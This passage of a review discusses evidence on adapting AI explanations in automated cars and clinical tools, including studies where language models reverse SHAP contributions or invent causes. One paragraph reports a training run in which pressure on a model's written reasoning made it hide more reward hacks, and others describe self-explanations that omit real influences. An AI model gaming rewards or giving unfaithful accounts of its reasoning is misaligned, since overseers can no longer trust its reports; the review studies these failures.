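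Passengers watched the road, did a counting task on the phone with regular breaks for advertisements, or watched a video on it. Hamid and colleagues paired each activity with two events, one more important than the other. After each event, passengers rated the car's communication on scales from 1 to 7. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the average when the car announced everything, followed by the average under the selective policy.

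| Event | Passenger's activity | Selective policy | Appropriateness | Interruption | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | Watching the road | Silent | 4.66 → 4.46 | 3.68 → 1.49 | 4.71 → 2.39 |
| Work zone | Watching the road | Silent | 4.37 → 4.61 | 3.90 → 1.63 | 3.85 → 2.51 |
| Emergency vehicle | Counting task | At once | 6.05 → 6.07 | 1.90 → 2.46 | 5.88 → 5.93 |
| Later arrival time | Counting task | Delayed | 4.17 → 5.20 | 4.02 → 2.56 | 3.98 → 4.22 |
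| Blocked drop-off point | Video | Delayed | 4.05 → 5.00 | 4.34 → 2.51 | 5.10 → 4.78 |
| Mild slowdown | Video | Silent | 3.68 → 5.20 | 4.39 → 2.20 | 3.56 → 2.44 |
| Average | | | 4.50 → 5.09 | 3.71 → 2.14 | 4.51 → 3.71 |

Passengers felt that the selective policy interrupted them much less and was somewhat more appropriate, but they found it less useful. Their trust in the car's decisions about when to speak was almost identical under the two policies, at 4.95 and 4.96.

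The large fall in interruption is partly built into the design, because the car did not mention three of the events and so could not interrupt the passenger with them. The two delayed messages are a better test because the passenger still received the information. Delaying them made them significantly less interrupting and more appropriate, without a significant change in usefulness. Almost all the loss of usefulness came from the three unmentioned events.

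Passengers also judged silence more appropriate only for the mild slowdown. For the pedestrian and the work zone, appropriateness did not differ significantly, even though passengers were watching the road and could see why the car acted. One of them wrote that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event". A passenger can see a pedestrian crossing without knowing whether the car has detected them or is slowing for another reason. Hamid and colleagues therefore suggest briefly acknowledging important events and giving the details later or not at all, but they did not test this.

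Passengers' pupils widened more during the pedestrian and work-zone events when the car stayed silent. Hamid and colleagues take this as a sign that people remained responsive to the road without narration. But pupils also widen with mental effort, so passengers might equally have been working harder to judge whether the car had detected the hazard.

The emergency vehicle case shows that such ratings depend on what came before. Both policies produced the same message at the same moment, yet passengers rated it as more interrupting under the selective policy (p = 0.036). Perhaps a voice stands out more in a car that is usually quiet, which could be an advantage for an urgent message.

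### Passengers who want to hear more

Passengers' trust in automated vehicles before the experiment strongly predicted which policy they preferred. The higher their prior trust, the more the selective policy improved their ratings of appropriateness (r = 0.79), trust (r = 0.72) and usefulness (r = 0.64). Prior trust was not significantly related to the change in interruption ratings. Wary passengers therefore appear to have wanted the announcements even though they did not seem to find them less interrupting than more trusting passengers did.

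The published averages and spreads allow a rough estimate of where the preference reverses. A straight line through the appropriateness ratings rises by about 0.86 for each extra point of prior trust. The average passenger had a prior trust of 3.51 and rated the selective policy 0.59 higher, so the line reaches zero at

3.51 − 0.59 / 0.86 ≈ 2.8

Passengers below that level would typically have found constant announcements more appropriate. A policy that raises the average can therefore make the ride worse for the most nervous passengers.

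The selective policy did not use this information and treated all passengers alike, adapting only to the event and the activity. The car could correct this without a camera by asking passengers at the start of the trip how much they want to hear. One participant suggested a quieter setting that people could choose. Thirty-three of the 41 participants had never used an automated vehicle, so they might choose differently after a month of uneventful rides.

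The experiment also supports fixed formats more than its name suggests, because Hamid and colleagues chose all six responses before recruiting anyone. A phone app told passengers which activity to do, so the car never had to detect what they were doing. Designers could write the same policy into a requirements table by adding a column for activity. A real car would have to detect the activity, and the experiment did not test what happens when the car misidentifies it.

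Each event had only one selective response, so the results cannot show whether a delayed message about the pedestrian would have been better than silence. When passengers rated each set of rides as a whole, they found the selective policy less disruptive (2.02 against 3.98), but their ratings of appropriateness, trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly. Hamid and colleagues did not test what passengers remembered, and passengers had no driving decisions to make, so the experiment did not measure safety.

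### Before or after the car acts

A delay that would not matter for an arrival time may make an explanation of a manoeuvre useless. In *Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019), 32 people took four rides in a simulated car that needed no supervision. In one ride, the car explained each unexpected action seven seconds beforehand, for example "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down." In another, it explained within a second after acting. In a third, it gave no explanation, and in the fourth, it explained a proposed action and asked for permission.

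People trusted the car more when it explained its actions beforehand than when it explained them afterwards (p = 0.018) or not at all (p = 0.013). When Du and colleagues averaged the two timings, explanations had no significant advantage over no explanation (p = 0.482). Anxiety and mental workload did not differ significantly between the rides. Asking for permission did not help much, and people considered the car that asked less intelligent than the one that only explained beforehand.

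This fits the delayed messages in *When 2Talk*. A passenger who hears 20 seconds late that the drop-off point is blocked can still use the news, but the reason for a lane change is less useful once the car has changed lanes. However, each of Du and colleagues' rides had its own three events, so the events may explain part of the difference instead of the timing.

A car at 50 km/h covers 97 metres in seven seconds, so it could not give seven seconds' notice of a person who appears between two parked vans.

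*What and When to Explain?* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2023) tested the timing of explanations with passengers riding on real roads. Mixed-reality displays either stayed on or appeared only in risky traffic. Kim and colleagues conclude that an estimate of traffic risk could control when explanations appear, particularly when passengers have too much information to take in. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) summarises the result more strongly, as a preference for explanations in risky traffic over continuous ones. On either reading, the study is relevant because it compares explanations timed to the situation with explanations that are always present, though it again measured passengers' experiences.

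Some of Kim's team later built *TimelyTale*, a dataset for assessing when passengers want explanations. Such data could help time a car's explanations but, as with air traffic controllers, a passenger's wish for an explanation is not evidence that it will help.

Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and Jirotka (2025) found that passengers became more anxious when specific explanations revealed errors in the car's perception. Vaguer messages would have avoided this anxiety by hiding the errors. Hiding them may be reasonable when a passenger cannot intervene, but the anxiety may be useful to someone who is supposed to supervise the car.

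### Understanding the situation

If explanations help people understand a situation, more complete explanations might be expected to help them more. Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou (2022), in *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving*, tested this with 340 people online. Participants watched six videos in which an automated car did something unexpected, such as stopping abruptly before a pedestrian came out from behind a bus. One group saw no explanation. The others saw messages that matched one, two or all three levels of situation awareness:

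- Perception: "Running pedestrian detected."
- Comprehension: the same, plus a statement that the pedestrian intends to cross.
- Projection: both of these, plus "90% risk of hitting a pedestrian."

Half the groups with explanations also heard the messages. Each video stopped partway through, and participants answered three questions about the scene. The maximum score was 18.

All three kinds of explanation raised scores significantly compared with no explanation. Scores did not differ significantly between the three, even between the shortest message and the longest. Adding speech to the text raised scores slightly (p = 0.040).

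The test probably overstates the benefit of explanations. A participant who is told that a pedestrian has been detected can answer a question about who is in front of the car without having looked at the road. Participants also had nothing else to do during the videos, which lasted 30 to 45 seconds. A passenger using a phone might benefit more from a message, or miss it altogether.

The ratings followed a different pattern from the scores. Only the two-part message raised trust significantly compared with no explanation (p = 0.011), and it also raised mental workload (p = 0.009). When the messages were text only, people were less satisfied with the three-part version than with the shorter ones, but speech made the three-part version more satisfying (p = 0.009). This gives some support to choosing the medium based on the amount of information, which designers could do before the car goes on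 sale.

Kim and colleagues also found that a simple display of what the car had detected improved passengers' ratings of situation awareness, safety and trust without adding to their mental burden, even though it did not explain why the car behaved as it did. This is encouraging for the remote operator's outlined camera image, which also shows only a detection.

How people rate a display can affect how they rate the car, though. In *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations*, Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022) found that people preferred displays of detected objects or of the car's own plans to displays of what other road users would do next. With the prediction displays, they also judged the car's abilities to be worse. A manufacturer could therefore raise trust by improving the graphics without changing how the car drives. The researchers also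 found signs of overtrust, which is a reason not to treat higher trust as an improvement in itself.

None of these studies compares an explanation fitted to what a person already knows with a generic one. The closest is the small liver-disease test of ContextualSHAP, which fitted the text to a type of reader and relied on people's ratings of their own understanding.

### What drivers do with a reason

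In one of the first experiments on explaining a car's actions, the explanations people preferred were not the ones that led to the safest driving. Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, had 64 students drive a 12 km course in a simulator. The students controlled the car, but it braked automatically if a collision was imminent, for example when somebody ran into the road. About a second before the car braked, some students heard what it was doing ("Car is braking"), some heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), some heard both, and the rest heard nothing.

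Students accepted the car more readily when its message included the reason for its action. Those who heard both the action and the reason had the most negative feelings but drove off the edge of the road least often, an average of 1.06 times, compared with 2.81 for those who heard only "Car is braking". Hearing only the reason made no difference to how often students drove off the edge, compared with hearing no message. Koo and colleagues suggest that announcing only the action made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they paid less attention to steering.

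The same design team could therefore choose opposite messages, depending on whether it asked drivers what they liked or counted how often they left the road. But road departures were the only one of six measures that differed significantly. The other five were collisions, speeding, red lights, missed stop signs and driving time. If the six measures were independent, chance alone would produce at least one significant difference about a quarter of the time.

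Later work points to a similar conflict. In *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving*, a dissertation by Manhua Wang, 39 drivers in a simulator preferred to receive more information, but the extra information may have slowed their responses to hazards. A designer who relied on drivers' preferences could therefore make them slower to react.

Neither experiment tested whether fitting explanations to the person or situation helps, because everyone in a group got the same content, whatever they were doing or already knew. The experiments show that wording can change behaviour, which must be true for fitted wording to be useful, but they do not show that one driver needs different wording from another.

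### Failures without a warning

A more demanding case is a car that misses a hazard and gives no alarm. Drivers of partly automated cars, which steer and brake but need constant supervision, have to notice such silent failures themselves. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested whether information projected onto the windscreen would help. They recruited 48 drivers aged 23 to 42 who were familiar with driver assistance, and divided them into four groups of 12:

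- No display.
- Coloured boxes and labels around the objects the car had detected.
- A green line showing the car's planned path for the next three to five seconds, with a shaded area for stopping.
- Both the boxes and the path.

Half of each group drove by day and half at night. The car drove itself around a simulated town and failed six times. Three failures involved hazards in plain view, such as roadworks, and three involved hazards that were hidden at first, such as a pedestrian who stepped out from behind an advertising board. Each hazard, or a clue to it, was visible for at least eight seconds.

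During a failure, the display showed no box around the hazard, or it showed the planned path running straight through the hazard. The driver could therefore notice an error that the software had not detected. This differs from most explanations of AI decisions because the useful evidence is something missing from the display.

Wang and colleagues report the outcome of 218 of the 288 failures. Drivers took over in 186 of these (85%). The type of display had no significant effect on whether they took over (p = 0.2). Road conditions mattered far more. Drivers took over less often at night, and had about 0.6 seconds less to spare when they did. They had about a second more to spare when the hazard was in plain view than when it was hidden.

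Drivers who saw only the boxes did feel better informed, rating their situation awareness 0.61 points higher than drivers without a display and 0.45 points higher than those who saw both boxes and path. Too many overlays at once may have been distracting.

Wang and colleagues then looked for an indirect effect, in which the display improves awareness and awareness improves takeovers. They estimated the two steps separately and multiplied them. For the boxes, the result on their model's scale is

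0.840 × 0.512 ≈ 0.43

which is significant, while the remaining direct effect of the boxes is almost zero, at 0.009. They conclude that the displays helped mainly by improving awareness. For the planned path, however, the indirect effect is +0.33 and the direct effect is −0.34. The direct effect is not significant, but the two add up to about zero, so the path display seems to have brought no overall improvement in takeovers.

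The timing of the ratings also weakens the evidence for the indirect effect. Drivers rated their awareness after each failure, when they already knew whether they had reacted. Those who had just avoided a pedestrian may have rated their awareness higher than those who had just hit one. The takeover could therefore have influenced the rating, rather than awareness influencing the takeover. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can affect such ratings. Freezing the simulation and asking questions before the failure would avoid this problem.

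The study was also too small to rule out an important benefit. By the usual statistical standards, each group would need roughly 290 failures to detect a halving in the share of missed takeovers, from 14.5% to about 7%. With six failures per driver, that means almost 50 drivers per group, and more if some drivers are consistently better than others. Each group had only 12 drivers. The drivers had also practised a silent failure beforehand, which probably made them more alert than usual.

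Drivers who saw the car's planned path trusted it about 16 points more than those without a display, and those who saw both the path and the boxes trusted it about 21 points more, on a scale where the overall average was 46. Yet the cars had the same six failures with or without a display. Extra trust can make the ride more pleasant for a passenger, but for a driver who has to catch the car's mistakes, it is an improvement only if the car is reliable enough to justify it.

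### Does the study support displays that adapt?

Wang and colleagues recommend displays that adjust to the driver and the situation. One of their reasons is a "night-time vigilance effect", in which drivers trust the car less in the dark but are more aware. In their tables, however, awareness was 0.25 points lower at night. Drivers' muscles showed signs of preparation more often at night, so the drivers may still have been more ready to act.

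The results show that driving at night was harder. However, the analysis did not test whether any display worked better by day than at night, so it does not show that drivers need a different display after dark.

Another suggestion is to estimate drivers' awareness from brain activity. Drivers who rated themselves as more aware tended to have weaker alpha waves, a rhythm linked to attention, at the back of the head. But the statistical model that included awareness, trust and the display accounted for only about 5% of the variation in that signal, so a car could not reliably use the signal to detect what an individual driver had missed.

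Silent failures are also a problem for displays that explain only when traffic is risky. If the software misses a pedestrian, its risk estimate won't account for that pedestrian. A display controlled by the same estimate would stay off, and the driver would lose the chance to notice the missing box. A display that suits passengers on Kim and colleagues' test rides could therefore be unsuitable for a supervising driver, unless a separate system estimates the risk. A constant, predictable display would give the driver that chance, a benefit that comfort ratings would not measure.

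### Clinicians and wrong advice

Clinicians face a similar problem when an AI system suggests a wrong diagnosis. *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and Shepard, 2023) tested whether explanations would help them notice the error. According to The Hospitalist, the survey ran from April 2022 to January 2023 and included clinicians from hospitals in 13 American states. They diagnosed patients from written cases and saw a series of six AI predictions. Jabbour and colleagues made some of the predictions systematically biased and randomly assigned the clinicians to see the predictions with or without image-based explanations.

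Clinicians' accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher with an ordinary model and its explanations than without AI. That gain includes the benefit of the model's advice, so it does not measure what the explanations added. Accuracy fell by 11.3 points with a biased model, and explanations did not significantly reduce that drop.

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the biased model's explanations openly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who noticed this had good reason to distrust the diagnosis, yet clinicians still did not recover their accuracy.

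This result is a serious problem for the view that one faithful explanation is enough. It does not establish that a fitted explanation would do better, because the study did not include any. Jabbour said that researchers still need better tools for telling clinicians why a model makes a decision "in a way that they can understand". Such tools could plausibly help. With an image, the clinician must recognise the marked area, decide that it has nothing to do with the diagnosis, and then reject advice that may otherwise look sensible. A sentence stating that the model relied on bone density would at least remove the first step.

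### When the advice is right

Explanations have also added little where the AI was helpful. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans, first without AI, then with its prediction, and finally with a heat map as well. Their accuracy rose significantly with the prediction, from 82.5% to 87.7%, but the further rise to 88.5% with the heat map was not significant.

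Across all 875 readings, the prediction added about 45 correct answers and the heat map added about seven more. Some of those seven may be due to the extra time, because the heat map came last. The neurosurgeons' results suggest that most of the benefit came from the advice, as opponents of explanations at the moment of decision would expect. But overall accuracy does not show whether the heat map helped on the scans where the AI was wrong.

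The review rated only eight studies, about 16% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 118 people saw one of three kinds of explanation, and counterfactual images led to better understanding, trust and satisfaction than two kinds of heat map. The participants were not medical experts, so the result is weak evidence of which method would suit a radiologist. Another of the eight surveyed 97 clinicians, who rated heat maps highly for clarity and trust, but it did not test how the clinicians would use the maps.

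*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a more favourable result from remote consultations, where explanations made clinicians more accurate. However, the researchers included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so anyone who always agreed with it would have scored perfectly. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether explanations help clinicians judge advice or merely persuade them to accept it. The researchers recognise this and recommend testing different kinds of AI error.

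Many papers include no such test. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues examined 274 papers on healthcare applications and excluded 84 because they had no evaluation with users. They conclude that the value of explanation methods still needs to be proven in practice.

### Evidence by outcome

The evidence that fitting explanations helps is strongest for comfort and weakest for safety. The table groups the evidence by what researchers measured. Its middle column lists comparisons between explanations with fitted content or timing and less well fitted ones. Its last column lists studies that compare explanations with none, or compare fixed kinds of explanation with one another.

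| Outcome | Does fitting help? | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort and trust | Hamid and colleagues: less interruption, no change in trust. Du and colleagues: more trust when the reason comes first | Wang and colleagues: more trust with a planned path than with no display |
| Understanding | Dwiyanti and colleagues: higher ratings from seven people | Avetisyan and colleagues: higher scores with any explanation than with none |
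| Reliance | No comparison in these studies | Jabbour and colleagues: no significant protection from biased advice |
| Task performance | No comparison in these studies | Koo and colleagues: fewer departures from the road with the action and the reason than with the action alone |
| Safety | No comparison in these studies | Wang and colleagues: no significant effect of the displays on takeovers |

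The evidence on comfort is mostly about the timing of messages rather than their content. It supports delaying a routine message until the passenger is free, but gives no reason to think that a car can choose the most useful content for each person. The MAHALO project in air traffic control comes closest to providing the missing evidence on reliance, but it personalised the advice rather than the explanation.

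Researchers could fill the gap in the evidence from hospitals by adding a third group of clinicians to the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues. This group would see the same biased predictions with an explanation fitted to the diagnosis they were making, such as a plain statement that the model had used the patient's bones and not the lungs. If these clinicians rejected more of the wrong predictions than clinicians who saw the usual images, without also rejecting more of the right ones, fitting the explanation would have improved their decisions.

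## How an adapted explanation can mislead

A better-adapted explanation might help clinicians reject wrong advice, but adapting it can also introduce errors. The explanation may be wrong about the system, for example if it names a reason that played no part in the decision. It may also be right about the system but wrong about the recipient or the situation. For example, a car might not mention ice on the road because it wrongly estimated that the passenger had noticed it.

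Bove and colleagues distinguish explanation failures that originate in the system from those that originate in users' own inferences. Adaptation adds a third source of failure, the system's inferences about the user. Errors about the system are easier to find than errors about the user, because an engineer can compare the explanation with a record of the decision but has no record of what the user knew.

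### Omission, simplification and distortion

An explanation of the braking car can depart from the full account in three ways:

- Omission leaves something out. "The car braked because it detected a person" does not mention that the figure stood between two vans.
- Simplification makes the account coarser. "The car stops for people in its path" reduces a calculation involving speed, distance and confidence to a rule of thumb.
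- Distortion makes the account false. "The car braked because a van was pulling out" names a cause that had no part in the decision.

Any explanation short enough to use omits or simplifies something. Whether that misleads the recipient depends on what they do next. The passenger can safely stay seated without hearing about the vans. But a pedestrian who has learned that the car stops for people in its path might step out 10 metres in front of it, even though the car needs 12 metres to stop from 50 km/h.

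An explanation can leave a false impression by omitting information, as when a nurse reads only about lactate. Designers can test for this by giving some nurses the whole record and others the shortened version, then comparing their conclusions.

### How a language model adds causes

A feature attribution contains inputs and numbers, but no reason why an input matters. For the intensive-care patient in the earlier example, lactate lowered the risk score by 0.05. Suppose a language model has to turn the attribution into a paragraph for the patient's family. A readable paragraph needs reasons, so the model draws on its training data, where high lactate is usually associated with danger. It might write that the raised lactate increased the risk because the tissues were short of oxygen. That sentence reverses the direction of the contribution and adds a bodily cause that is not in the attribution.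 It is also medically plausible, so a doctor might well believe it.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that language models can distort faithful explanations by over-interpreting them, leaving things out or inventing causal claims. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) measured how often explanations written by language models contradict the attribution they are based on. Five language models explained a predictive model's unfavourable predictions about 400 people in datasets on credit, employment and education, using the three inputs with the largest SHAP values for each prediction. The table shows how often the explanations correctly gave an input's value, the direction of its contribution and its rank.

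| Language model | Value | Direction | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

Each text covers three inputs, so it has three chances to contain an error. If the errors were independent, about 4% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's texts and 64% of GPT-4o mini's would reverse at least one input's contribution.

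In 86% of the direction errors, the text presented something in the person's favour as a reason for the decision against them. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements "plausible falsehoods" and found that they arise in two ways. Sometimes the language model follows an association instead of the data. Among Saudi employees, having one to five years of experience always counted in a person's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience goes with stability and commitment. In other cases, none of the three inputs supported the decision, so the language model invented a reason. For a third of the students, all three inputs pointed towards passing, but two of the language models still described risks and told students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past".

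The same error can occur with hospital alarms. A patient's score can cross the threshold even though one of the main inputs is reassuring, and a language model explaining the alarm may present that input as a reason for it. The error rates could be quite different in hospitals, since none of the datasets was medical. The two most expensive language models were also the most accurate, so newer ones are probably more accurate still. But a car may have to run a small language model if there is no time to wait for a reply from a data centre, and the two small ones made the most direction errors.

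*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) reports that credit-risk explanations from a language model failed even a minimal faithfulness check, although the researchers had built the software as the literature recommends. It adds that people prefer text to a table of attributions, which makes an error in the text worse than one in the table. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) describes such texts as "trust heuristics" rather than decision aids, so good writing may make people trust the AI without helping them judge its advice. Satisfaction surveys are unlikely to reveal the problem, because people can be as satisfied with empty explanations as with useful ones.

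### When a language model makes the decision

If a language model made the decision itself, the explanation may be its own account of its reasons. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) tested these accounts on medical questions by changing one fact at a time, such as a test result, and measuring how much the answer depended on it. In one example, Claude's explanations always mentioned the patient's vital signs on arrival, which had an effect of only 0.07 on its answer. The patient's mental state was among the strongest influences on GPT-4o's answer, but only 10% of its explanations mentioned it.

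*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that language models' explanations of their own choices help predict what the models will do in other cases. However, about 7% of explanations from leading models and 15% from small ones led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could swerve and kill four women or stay on course and kill four men. It chose to stay on course and explained that it would avoid active measures because the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men.

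The reasoning a model writes while working on a task can also leave out what drove its output. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's safety card for its Gemini 4 Argon model. A small training run, which was not part of any production model, put direct pressure on the written reasoning. During the run, the share of "reward hacks" (tricks that earn a good score without doing the task properly) that the reasoning left out rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

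An adapted explanation should therefore start from a record of what the software measured and did. For the braking car, the record would list the detected objects, distances, speeds and braking commands, not a paragraph that a model wrote about them.

### Are the versions consistent?

After a crash, the passenger, the operator and the investigator may compare the explanations they were given. If the passenger was told that the car stopped "as a precaution" and the investigator's file shows a false detection, the passenger has good reason to distrust the next message. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) warn in *Explainability of Large Language Models* that language models can adapt their output to a person's perceived age, cultural background or emotional state, which creates a risk of targeted manipulation. For instance, a manufacturer could give nervous passengers soothing messages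 that hide the car's errors.

Versions of an explanation can differ greatly in length and detail and still be consistent. A reasonable minimum is that every statement in every version follows from the same record and that no version contradicts another. Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *Who Are You Explaining To?*, built software around the first part of this requirement. For each patient, it creates a fixed "card" with the predicted risk of diabetes or stroke, the SHAP values, the meaning of each input and limits on what the text may claim. It then produces a separate explanation for the patient, the clinician and a data scientist. For each explanation, one language model plans the text, a second writes it and a third compares it with the card. The third can trigger up to two revisions, and the software keeps every draft and review.

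In one stroke case, the patient's text listed hypertension and gender among the reasons for a positive prediction, although both had pushed the prediction the other way. The reviewing model detected the error and returned the text. But it receives only one audience's text at a time, so versions for two audiences can both pass while giving different impressions. For example, a patient's version might list factors the patient can change before factors that contributed more.

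*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) recommends linking each audience's explanation to the same evidence, with version numbers, and preserving assumptions and disagreements. It also notes that privacy may restrict who can see the evidence, but should not be used to hide limitations that matter to the recipient. For example, a passenger may have no right to see the car's pictures of passers-by, but can still learn that the detection was uncertain.

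Another test is to keep the decision the same and change only what the software knows about the person. Van den Bulck and colleagues did this with personal characteristics that the predictive model had not used. In a dataset on law school admissions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote explanations with a disclaimer that such characteristics had played no role for 38% of non-white applicants, and for 10% when the researchers relabelled the same applicants as white. These disclaimers took up space in texts limited to 250 words. The texts for non-white applicants mentioned 14.7% of the less important inputs when the language model was given their race, and 28.0% when it was not.

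Even the language model with the most accurate directions of the five therefore gave some people less information, for reasons unrelated to the decision. Car designers could run the same test for experience or workload by giving the software one braking record and two descriptions of the passenger, then checking which facts appear in only one of the messages.

### Templates and automatic checks

The simplest protection against invented causes is a template, such as "[Object] detected ahead. Please stay seated." The software fills in the object from its record and cannot add anything else. A template for SHAP values can use "raised" for every positive number and "lowered" for every negative one, so it never gets the direction of a contribution wrong. But templates can't answer a question nobody foresaw. As a compromise, a language model could choose among approved sentences without writing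 any itself.

If a language model writes the text, software can check it. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) describes a system in which a language model extracts the order, direction and value of four inputs from the explanation. An ordinary program compares these with the SHAP table and reports any mismatch, and a language model then revises the text. The researchers started with 100 explanations, deliberately using the worst of four sets. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 doing the extraction and revision, the number with errors fell from 30 to 6 after one revision and to 3 after the next. Adding a component to make the text flow better made the order less accurate on four of the five datasets.

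The check has several gaps:

- The extracting model makes mistakes, mostly by reporting errors in texts that are correct. Having five models vote on what a text contained improved the results for four of the five writing models.
- If a text gives no number, the check counts the value as correct, so "several past failures" passes however many there were.
- It covers only order, direction and value. One text stated that a high number of failed classes indicates low engagement with education. The check has no way to reject this, although the table contains nothing about engagement.
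- It assumes that the SHAP values are themselves faithful to the model.

Automatic checks are much better at catching an explanation that reverses the direction of a feature's contribution than one that adds a cause. Catching added causes takes either a human reader or a rule against causal claims. Repeated revision also takes time, and ContextualSHAP took too long to generate even a single text for use in a moving car, so the car has to rely on templates.

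### Estimating what the recipient needs

An explanation can pass every check against the record and still not suit its reader. The patient versions from Musicco and colleagues were the easiest of the three to read, but a standard readability formula still rated them at a level requiring 12 years of schooling. Adapting explanations while a system is running is harder, because the system must estimate a person's state from moment to moment.

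*Your Interface, Your Control* (Gomaa, Engel and colleagues, 2025) describes the main methods for measuring drivers' attention and workload. An eye tracker records where the driver looks and for how long, and software uses this to infer what has the driver's attention, but a driver can look at a pedestrian without noticing them. Electrodes on the scalp can pick up changes in brain activity. As a task gets harder, theta waves at the front of the head tend to strengthen and alpha waves further back tend to weaken, so researchers use the ratio of the two as an index of workload. In an experiment the paper cites, people guided aeroplanes onto a landing strip in a game, and the index rose with the number of planes.

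A car can detect that a video is playing on its screen or that the driver is typing, but this is weak evidence of how absorbed the driver is.

An index that rises on average can still be wrong about one person at one moment. Gomaa and colleagues write that physiological measures of workload can be extremely hard to replicate and depend heavily on interpretation, so they used NASA's workload questionnaire as their guide. A driver cannot fill out a questionnaire before a hazard. The weak link with alpha waves in the study of silent failures suggests that brain signals may be even less useful for detecting what a driver has noticed.

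Errors in these estimates matter more when the estimates control urgent messages. Gomaa and colleagues used two simulator studies, with 37 and 29 participants, to suggest rules for warning drivers that they must take over. They suggest shorter notice and a display on the centre console for hazards in simple surroundings, and longer notice and a display in the driver's line of sight for non-hazardous events in complex surroundings. If the car misclassifies a complex junction as simple, the driver could get less time and a warning in the wrong place.

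Sensing more about the person receiving the explanation doesn't help when the car is wrong about the road. If the vision network mistakes a cardboard figure for a pedestrian, "Person detected ahead" accurately reports the network's output but is false. Shortening the message or reading it more calmly doesn't correct the error. If the passenger, operator and investigator all receive versions of the same false detection, their agreement is no evidence that the car was right. And if the car misses a real pedestrian, as in the silent failures, there is no detection to explain. The operator's live camera image is a better safeguard because it lets the operator check the road without relying on the network's label.

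### The cost of silence

Suppose, with invented figures, that an unneeded message costs 1 because it interrupts the passenger, and that a missed necessary one costs 20. Let *p* be the probability that the passenger already knows what the message would tell them. Speaking is wasteful only if the passenger knows, so its expected cost is *p* × 1. Silence does harm only if the passenger does not know, so its expected cost is 20 × (1 − *p*). Silence is the better choice only if

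20 × (1 − *p*) < *p*, or *p* > 20/21 ≈ 95%

Even when the car is 90% sure that the passenger knows about the ice, the average loss is 2 if it stays silent and only 0.9 if it speaks.

A fairly good sensor may not reach this threshold. Imagine that half of all passengers notice the ice. An eye tracker reports "noticed" for 90% of those who have and, wrongly, for 10% of those who haven't. When it reports "noticed", the probability that the passenger really knows is

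0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 90%

so the car should still mention the ice. The sensor can justify silence only if its rate of wrong "noticed" reports falls below 4.5%.

The threshold for staying silent depends on how much harm a missed message or an interruption would do. If missing a message about a later arrival time does only 2 units of harm, the car can stay silent once the probability that the message is unneeded reaches two-thirds. For an air traffic controller in heavy traffic, an interruption might do 5 units of harm instead of 1, which lowers the threshold from 95% to 80%. Each unneeded message can also do more harm than the last, because people who hear many of them may stop listening or turn the voice off.

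The default should therefore depend on the message. The car should give facts whose absence could hurt someone unless it has strong evidence that the passenger already knows them. It can leave out routine news or hold it for a better moment. A weak estimate justifies adding or repeating a fact, but not removing one. If the sensors fail or give conflicting readings, the car should return to its standard message.

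Designers also need to record the messages that the car withholds. A passenger can complain about an unneeded message but may not know that a necessary one was withheld. Without a record, designers would get feedback only on the unneeded messages and would probably make the car too quiet.

### What supporters of adaptation can reply

People who favour adaptation can point out that fixed formats also rely on estimates. A standard message that never mentions ice leaves it out for every passenger, including those who haven't noticed it. Some errors in the text are also unrelated to adaptation, such as the mismatched reasons in the hospital display that Dhar and colleagues designed by hand.

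Supporters can also let people control the level of detail. Gomaa and colleagues distinguish explicit personalisation, in which drivers choose among preset options, from implicit personalisation, in which the system infers their preferences from their behaviour. They focus on the implicit kind because it is less intrusive. A car could combine the two by letting the passenger set a minimum level of detail and letting the software add more. However, someone who has never seen the car make a mistake may set the minimum too low, so warnings should not depend on this setting.

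Another safeguard is to keep a standard version available through a button that is always in the same place, and to mark every message that the software has shortened. A wrong estimate then does less harm. If half of the passengers who needed a withheld message found it in time, the expected harm from missing it would fall from 20 to 10, and the confidence required to withhold it would fall from 95% to 91%. The change is small because the other half would still miss it. Like the layered displays, the button helps only people who suspect that something is missing and have time to look, so anything a person must act on at once still belongs in the message that everyone gets.

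## What regulators and safety assessors can accept

Before a car that adapts its messages can carry passengers, its manufacturer has to convince someone outside the company that the messages are safe. In many safety-critical industries, engineers do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. DNV, a company that assesses industrial risks, says these arguments connect claims like "the system is safe" to the evidence and assumptions behind them.

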